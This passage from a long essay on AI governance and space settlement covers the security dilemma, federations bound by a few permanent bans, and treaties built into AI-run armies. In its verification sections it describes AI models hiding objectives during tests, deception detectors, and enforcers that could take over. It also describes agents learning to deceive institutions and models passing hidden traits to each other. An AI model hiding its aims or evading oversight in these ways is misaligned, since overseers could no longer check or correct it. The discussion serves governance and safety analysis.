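Torres expects a much more violent future. In the *Nautilus* article, settlers adapt to different worlds and redesign their own bodies and minds until they become different species with different cultures. They understand each other less and less, and some begin to doubt whether the others are conscious. They stop trusting each other, and each builds defences that the others mistake for preparations to attack. This is the security dilemma, a concept from international relations, and it can lead to war even if everyone wants peace.

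People on Earth have escaped the dilemma by setting up governments to keep order. Torres thinks distance rules this out in space, because a government can't keep order if its police arrive decades late. Deterrence fails as well, because the victim of an attack may not know which of perhaps billions of nearby species to punish. Torres also observes that defences have often lagged behind weapons, and that a species could be annihilated during a short period of vulnerability. A peaceful species might therefore decide to strike first.

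Torres credits the political scientist Daniel Deudney, whose book *Dark skies* argues that colonization itself poses severe threats. According to The Space Review, Deudney bases this on twelve geopolitical propositions, puts space settlement in the same category as nuclear war, and wants humanity to give up settlement or at least postpone it for several centuries. *Book review*, a post by a self-described adversary of Deudney, praises his careful account of the views he attacks but finds little support for his prediction that his policies would do better.

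In *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity*, the astronomer Milan Ćirković replies that Torres treats all distances alike. Delays within the solar system are minutes or hours, and he thinks delays between nearby stars would be comparable to those in ancient empires, especially for people who lived much longer. Only delays across a whole galaxy or beyond would have some of the effects Torres describes. This is a fair correction, but ancient empires are a poor precedent for keeping values intact.

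Ćirković also doubts that anyone would have much to gain from war. Defenders could destroy whatever the invaders had come to steal, and billions of undefended stars would be available elsewhere. He dismisses the galaxy-destroying weapons that Torres mentions, because pulling the Milky Way's stars apart would take at least ten million years and more energy than 3,000 Suns would release if all their mass were converted to energy.

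His claim that future minds will leave aggression behind is weaker. He reasons that aggression comes from natural selection, which designed minds would escape. But fear alone can create a security dilemma, and a race for territory like the one Hanson describes would bring selection back. Strong defences are a better answer to Torres, because a settlement that can survive a first strike has less reason to launch one.

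Ćirković's most serious objection is that Torres's argument is really against diversity. People on Earth will also redesign themselves and develop new ways of life, and they will be much closer to their enemies. If diversity leads to war, somebody would have to suppress it on Earth too, and Ćirković thinks history's worst atrocities came from attempts to impose uniformity. Torres could reply that people on Earth can at least share a government that responds in time.

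Ćirković expects some groups to try to spread dangerous ideas, but thinks radio signals and self-copying software would require far fewer resources than armies. He expects settlements to get better at resisting such ideas, as computers have with viruses. If he is wrong, a settlement that no fleet could conquer might still lose its values to a neighbour with a powerful transmitter. Refusing to listen to anyone would protect the settlement, but would also cut it off from corrections sent from home.

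## Can shared rules be fixed while members stay free to differ?

Members that are close enough to affect each other could permanently fix a few shared rules and leave everything else to each member, an arrangement between a single government and complete independence. In one version, no member may conquer another, build weapons that could destroy everyone, or seize power permanently. Members keep control of religion, law, family life and most of the economy.

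Nobody can reliably undo any of these acts. A member that adopts a foolish religion can drop it later, but a conquered member can't return to its own values unless the conqueror lets it. So the floor protects members' ability to correct mistakes without requiring anyone to decide in advance what the mistakes are. It isn't neutral, because a member whose founding values call for conquest can't live by them. According to the blog post *The Intrinsic Value of Diversity* (2026), the philosophers Olivia Bailey and Thi Nguyen argue that unusual moral visions will mostly be mistaken but a few may prove to be advances, as early opposition to slavery did. Their defense of diversity also has limits, and doesn't extend to Nazis.

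The ban on weapons matters more as the number of independent powers grows. Forethought's *The value of moral diversity* points out that adding powerholders raises the chance that at least one has rare and valuable moral views, but also the chance that at least one wants to destroy everything. If a fraction *p* of potential powerholders are of a given type, the chance that a group of *N* includes at least one of them is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ.

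| Powerholders | Chance of including a type found in 1 in 10,000 | Chance of including a type found in 1 in a million |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1% | 0.001% |
| 10,000 | 63% | 1% |
| 1,000,000 | Practically 100% | 63% |

If the first type is the moral pioneer and the second the destroyer, 10,000 powerholders looks like a good number and a million looks dangerous. In the article's models, the best number is between 10,000 and a million, or about 10,000 once they include destroyers. These rates are guesses, and the article considers it rather unlikely that one actor could do so much damage. But a floor of shared rules that kept weapons that destructive out of everyone's hands would remove the model's main reason for limiting the number of powers. A federation of ten would gain less from diversity than one of thousands. Powerful people also reflect better when equals disagree with them, and the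 article expects most of that gain to come from moving from one powerholder to somewhere between ten and a hundred, so a federation of ten might get much of it. The article also assumes that powerholders differ as much as two randomly chosen people do, but members with the same founders may differ less.

### An army that refuses to invade

William MacAskill's Forethought essay on path-dependence describes how a dominant power could use AI to enforce a constitution. The power could design all military and police AIs to obey the constitution and refer disputes to a stored AGI, much like the stored judges described earlier. MacAskill compares consulting this AGI to summoning the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to interpret the American Constitution.

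Two countries could do the same with a treaty. Each would build the treaty into its own armed forces, so that its army would refuse if its ruler ordered an invasion. No international army would have to arrive in time to stop it. This would be especially useful for distant members, because settlers would take the restraint with them. MacAskill thinks both sides might want such treaties to avoid the waste of war and economic conflict, but doesn't assume that every treaty would last forever.

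Each side would need to verify that every military and police system in the other country was aligned with the treaty. This includes checking that the country had no hidden army, that its known systems had no secret aim that overrode the treaty, and that nobody could later retrain them undetected. MacAskill says this should be possible in principle if future researchers can read an AGI's goals from its internal workings.

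### What nobody can check yet

Testing how a system behaves isn't enough. In *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) point out that a model that hides an objective during tests leaves the same record as one with nothing to hide. Inspecting a model's internal activity works better. In one study they cite, detectors that did this caught 95 to 99 per cent of deceptive responses while wrongly flagging 1 per cent of honest ones. But outside inspectors don't currently have the access needed to run such detectors, and a 1 per cent false alarm rate is high for a treaty between rivals. If inspectors checked one response from each of a million honest military machines, they would get about 10,000 false alarms.

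Verifying an AI system's aims would be harder than inspecting nuclear missiles, because no measurement of those aims would convince all experts. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes how inspectors enforced a treaty on intermediate-range missiles by measuring neutron emissions, which differ between types of missile. Any trained expert could check the result.

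Checking what computers are doing is more promising. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, propose six largely independent methods: security features in chips, taps on the cables between them, sensors that measure things like power use, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and espionage. Many of the technical parts don't exist yet or haven't been tested against serious attempts to cheat. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, think physical inspections of data centres can often make up for missing technology. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording the traffic between a data centre and the outside world, which would give inspectors raw evidence for later checks.

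These methods could help enforce a limit on the computing power used to train an AI. But a ban on conquest depends on what the finished AI would do if its ruler ordered it to conquer, and even a complete record of its training might not show that. Detecting a violation also doesn't guarantee that anyone can stop it. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), an overview of verification and enforcement, doesn't cover how the United States and China would check each other's domestic enforcement, or what should happen after a violation is detected.

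Timing is also a problem. MacAskill argues that some power-sharing agreements are feasible only if people work on them before AI starts to transform the world, perhaps because nobody knows yet who will come out ahead. The tools to verify such an agreement may arrive only afterwards, when the leading power has less reason to sign.

### How much the floor covers, and who reads it

A longer list of shared rules prevents more harm but also changes the members' values. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) gives the example of the Mormon Church, which treated polygamy as a defining practice until the US government pressed it hard to stop. In 1890 the Church's president announced a revelation against plural marriage, and most Mormons now disapprove of it. Outside pressure to change a practice ended up changing beliefs as well. It is hard to say whether the Mormons of 1850 would have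 accepted this after informed reflection, but each shared rule could have a similar effect on some members.

A short list of shared rules still allows selection among members, since a ban on war doesn't stop a fast-growing member from buying most of the resources. A list with only three bans would therefore need to count extreme economic dominance as a way of seizing power, or add a limit on growth.

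This gives whoever interprets the floor a lot of influence. Suppose one member broadcasts a message so persuasive that its neighbour's leaders adopt its values and hand over their territory. If that counts as conquest, the interpreter can ban persuasion, including the moral arguments members need in order to learn from each other. If it doesn't, a member can lose its values and its independence without any use of force. Neither reading is obviously wrong, but a central interpreter that always chose the broader reading would gradually centralize the federation, as courts have done in human federations.

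Letting members appoint differently built interpreters would slow this down. The federation could also permit an act unless nearly all the interpreters agreed that the floor banned it, and send the remaining disputes to the members as proposed amendments. Members would then keep more freedom, but a clever violator could find loopholes more easily.

### Amendment and expiry

Shared rules that nobody can change preserve any mistakes made when they were written. For example, suppose a treaty's ban on conquest protects only "recognized members", and settlers later find intelligent beings whom nobody has recognized. Conquering them would be legal, even with every copy of the treaty intact and every army obeying it.

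Members can fix a mistaken shared rule by amending it, but the threshold for amendment matters. If a simple majority can add rules, it can ban things that it doesn't care about but a minority values highly. Forethought's essay on compromise lists this among the ways to lose a very good future. If amendments require near-unanimity, any member that profits from a mistake can veto the correction, and the settlers' home world would have an obvious reason to use that veto. Human constitutions that were easy to amend tended to last longer, but few of them had to prevent an act that would permanently end them.

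Rules could also expire unless members renew them. Suppose the ban on conquest comes up for renewal every century and has a 99.9 per cent chance of passing each time. It will more likely than not lapse within 70,000 years, because 0.999⁷⁰⁰ is just under one half, and one lapse may be enough to allow a conquest. A founding mistake would also probably last for most of that time if each review had only a one-in-a-thousand chance of fixing it.

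Expiry also lets members renegotiate when their relative power has changed. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) notes that countries' incentives may depend heavily on the size of the leader's lead, which it assumes is about seven months for the United States over China. A member that has pulled much further ahead by the renewal date will have little reason to accept the old terms. The paper also suggests that countries will trust an ending condition more if it has worked in earlier agreements, but no agreement has had to last thousands of years.

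It seems safer to let detailed rules and official interpretations expire while the three bans stay in force until members agree on a replacement. The bans would still need review, because permanent bans work only if they remain good enough for minds the founders never imagined. *Which Future?* (Nielsen, 2026) argues that a civilization has to solve the alignment problem repeatedly, since even a society of superintelligent machines would worry about its own successors.

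### Who may leave, and what members share

Members could have a right to withdraw from joint projects, courts and trade, but not from the three bans, because otherwise a member that wanted to conquer its neighbours could leave first. This would make the bans more like permanent law than a treaty, and future generations could escape a bad one only by persuading the other members to amend it.

Individuals are different. If people can leave a member, its rulers have some reason to treat them well, and outsiders can learn about abuses from those who leave. Departures also change the member's values. On the earlier hundred-point scale of support for individual liberty, suppose half of a member's people are at 30 and half at 70. If everyone at 70 moves away, the member's average falls from 50 to 30, although nobody has changed their mind. Free movement would therefore help people keep their values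 while making members more extreme and more different from each other. It also requires somewhere else to admit the people who leave.

Even a small amount of copying between groups makes their values converge, and models built on the same base model can pass hidden traits to each other through training data. Members could exchange arguments, evidence and visitors while building their AI systems separately. This would still let people change their minds for reasons, while closing some of the routes by which values spread unnoticed.

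### A case: minds that never dissent

Suppose one of ten members creates a billion digital minds to do its work, and engineers them to enjoy it and never dissent. The other nine find out and want to stop that member.

The bans on conquest and on weapons don't apply. The ban on permanently seizing power doesn't apply either if the interpreter reads it as protecting members only from each other. But if it also protects people from their own rulers, the member has probably broken it, because rulers whose whole workforce can never oppose them have little to fear from anyone else.

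If the interpreter chooses the broader reading, inspectors need evidence that the contented minds won't provide. They would have to examine how the member made those minds, looking for training that removed the capacity to object. They could also copy one of the minds, restore that capacity and ask the copy what it thinks. But different ways of restoring it may produce copies with different opinions, and there was never an original person to compare them with.

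A right to leave is useless to a mind that is unable to want to leave. The shared rules would need to go further and require that every mind be able to reconsider its aims. This would stop a member from creating minds that can't want to leave, but it would also restrict what people may do to themselves. MacAskill expects that some people will use future technology to make their own convictions unshakeable, like a religious zealot who chooses to become incapable of doubt. The requirement would also outlaw the treaty's enforcers, which are minds engineered never to dissent from the treaty. The founders would have to make an exception for them, and a ruler could then try to pass off a whole workforce as enforcers.

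A member that creates a billion loyal minds also threatens the floor of shared rules. If votes on amendments depend on population, those minds give it a billion more votes. Giving each member one vote avoids this, unless a member can split itself into twenty members. The rules about who votes and who counts as a member therefore need as much protection as the bans themselves.

This member does extremely well by any measure of drift. Its values will stay the same because it has made so few minds capable of changing them. That is a good reason to judge the design by more than drift, and to include the rule about reconsidering aims despite that rule's difficulties. The three bans exist to keep mistakes correctable, and one of the main ways of finding mistakes is lost when the population can't object.

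### Would the enforcer take over?

An enforcer strong enough to stop any member from conquering the others could presumably conquer them itself. It could also add to the list of rules until members had little left to decide for themselves.

In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) study a similar problem: how the United States could convince its rivals that it wouldn't use very powerful AI to threaten their survival. A country's good behaviour now is weak evidence of how it would act with far more power. Its intentions may also change, because new people take over or the same people come to want different things. In a federation, such a change would be value drift in the enforcer. Patell and Guest think it would be difficult to make credible promises if everyone were certain that one country was about to dominate, and easier if rivals were unsure. They also discuss steps that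 would make an attack very difficult or impossible, whatever the country later wanted. A federation would do better to rely on such steps than on the enforcer's good character.

One such step is to divide control by requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action, as Baker and colleagues suggest. Suppose ten members each hold a key and decide independently whether to approve an action. Each has an 80 per cent chance of approving a justified action and a 20 per cent chance of being tricked or pressured into approving an unjustified one.

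| Approvals needed | Unjustified action goes ahead | Justified action fails |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 10 | 32% | 0.008% |
| 5 of 10 | 3.3% | 0.6% |
| 6 of 10 | 0.6% | 3.3% |
| 8 of 10 | 0.008% | 32% |

A threshold near the middle protects fairly well against both errors. But if all ten members take advice from the same AI model, they may in effect cast a single vote, and both error rates then rise back to 20 per cent whatever the threshold.

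MacAskill's treaty divides enforcement further. Each member builds the treaty's restraints into its own forces, so there need be no central army to capture. But all these forces follow the same text, and perhaps run the same code, so one flaw could disarm every defender or turn every army on its own citizens. Members could reduce this risk by building their enforcers separately, though that would make them harder for the others to inspect.

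A treaty built into every army might count as a singleton, since a moral code that everyone follows can count as one. With only three bans, though, the treaty leaves taxation and most other matters to its members. The objection that it creates a unified order is therefore mainly a concern that more rules will be added.

Nielsen observes that monitoring also gives those who watch power over those they watch, and he calls trusted governing authorities a single point of failure. He would prefer safeguards that work by design, such as physical tests that let nuclear inspectors confirm a fact without learning anything else. He says nobody yet knows how to do this for surveillance in general.

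### Can members bargain over what the floor allows?

A short floor of shared rules will permit some things that most members regard as atrocities. If it permitted the billion obedient minds, the other nine members could still offer their maker something in return for changing what it does. Ord's *Moral Trade* describes exchanges that leave both sides thinking that the world is better or that they have better met their obligations. The nine could supply machines that do the same work without having minds, and the maker might readily accept if it only wants the work done.

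Compromise can be better for both sides than fighting. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Gains from Trade through Compromise* gives an example in which one group wants to reduce the suffering of wild animals and another wants to leave nature alone. If they fight for control, each has an expected value of 50. If the first group uses only the methods that the second minds least, each can get 60 for certain. Forethought's essay describes a much larger bargain, in which people with ordinary ideas of a good life get the Milky Way and a small group that wants as many happy lives as possible gets every other reachable galaxy. Both would get nearly everything they wanted. The essay predicts that superintelligent AI will make such contracts far more reliable than they are today.

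Bargaining works badly when two groups want the same resources for different purposes and neither can ever have enough. Similar values can make this worse. Two groups that both want to fill the universe with worship, but of different gods, have less to offer each other than either has to offer an environmentalist. Federation members that share the same founders and have drifted slightly apart could easily be in this position.

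Threats are a more serious problem. A member that knows its neighbours will pay to protect digital minds could start creating a billion more so that they pay it to stop. Forethought warns that even if members rarely carry out such threats, the harm could outweigh much of the good in the future, and it is unsure whether members could agree on a stable legal system to prevent threats. The floor could ban threats, but an interpreter would have to decide whether the member would have created the minds without the prospect of payment.

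The victims, the obedient minds, also have no place in the bargain because they own nothing. Their interests count only as far as somebody with resources cares about them, and if nobody does, trade won't help them. Bargaining can make a short floor much less harsh, but it can't replace a rule against the worst treatment.

Trade can also change what the traders value. Forethought suggests that people who value pleasure and people who value wisdom might build a shared society whose inhabitants have plenty of both. People who grow up in it may come to value the mixture, and after a few generations perhaps nobody will hold either of the original views.

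### Recent proposals for plural AI orders

Several recent writers want power over AI to stay divided. *All Watched Over*, an essay by someone who works on AI safety, argues that no one should have a monopoly on intelligence, not even a well-meaning AI. It credits the survival of the United States to checks and balances rather than to saintly presidents. It accepts that more computing power makes AI more capable, which favours a few very large data centres, but says societies can still choose how to distribute control. Others think AI is too dangerous for anyone but a government, a careful company or an aligned AI to control. The essay agrees that the dangers are real but says governments have often used real threats to take away people's freedom, and it doubts that centralized means can lead to a decentralized future.

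Tech Policy Press' *AI Safety Requires Pluralism, Not a Single Moral Operating System* argues that the biggest danger is giving every AI the same all-purpose morality. It recommends that AI systems in dangerous specialized work follow the ethics of their profession, as surgeons and soldiers do, and that public policy encourage as much diversity among models as possible. Professional codes are a sensible guide for a surgical robot, but they depend on a society that has already agreed on the purpose of surgeons' work.

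Another group of proposals starts from the idea that advanced AI may consist of many agents rather than a single mind. *Moltbook and the pluralist turn in AGI governance* describes *Distributional AGI Safety*, a December 2025 paper from Google DeepMind suggesting that general intelligence could emerge from a network of cheaper, specialized agents. The DeepMind paper suggests that such a network may be easier to govern than one large system, because inspectors can record what agents pass to each other. It proposes institutions to shape these exchanges, safety standards for each agent, monitoring for unexpected group behaviour, and regulation that holds somebody responsible. It also acknowledges that the network might become generally intelligent without anybody noticing at first.

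The Moltbook essay finds a tension between this proposal and Beren Millidge's view that competition can produce cooperation. If Millidge is right, intervening early could prevent useful institutions from developing, but waiting is reckless if a network can become dangerous without anyone noticing. Whoever builds the governing system also gains real power, which the essay says needs democratic approval. Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, is poor evidence for either side because most of its agents were copies of one model. What looked like a shared culture may have been that model's habits repeated thousands of times.

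*Governance by Design* (Ruan, 2026) offers the most detailed institutional plan. It adapts the sociologist Talcott Parsons's theory that every lasting society must secure resources, pursue common goals, manage conflict and preserve its values. Ruan derives sixteen institutions from these needs and divides their work into 64 functions. He found at most 19 per cent of these functions in OpenClaw, the open network of agents to which Moltbook belongs. The agents had plenty of technical infrastructure but almost nothing for making collective decisions or preserving values, and the institutions they had did not coordinate with each other.

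Ruan acknowledges the strong objection that Parsons assumed societies tend to hold together, whereas agents under competitive pressure may learn to deceive and to treat institutions as obstacles. Ruan replies that the plan specifies what a lasting society of agents would need and doesn't predict that agents will comply, so its enforcement has to withstand agents trying to defeat it. That is a fair defence of the list, but the plan still depends on the same unsolved problem as MacAskill's treaty, which is how to tell whether an agent that obeys the rules today intends to keep obeying them.
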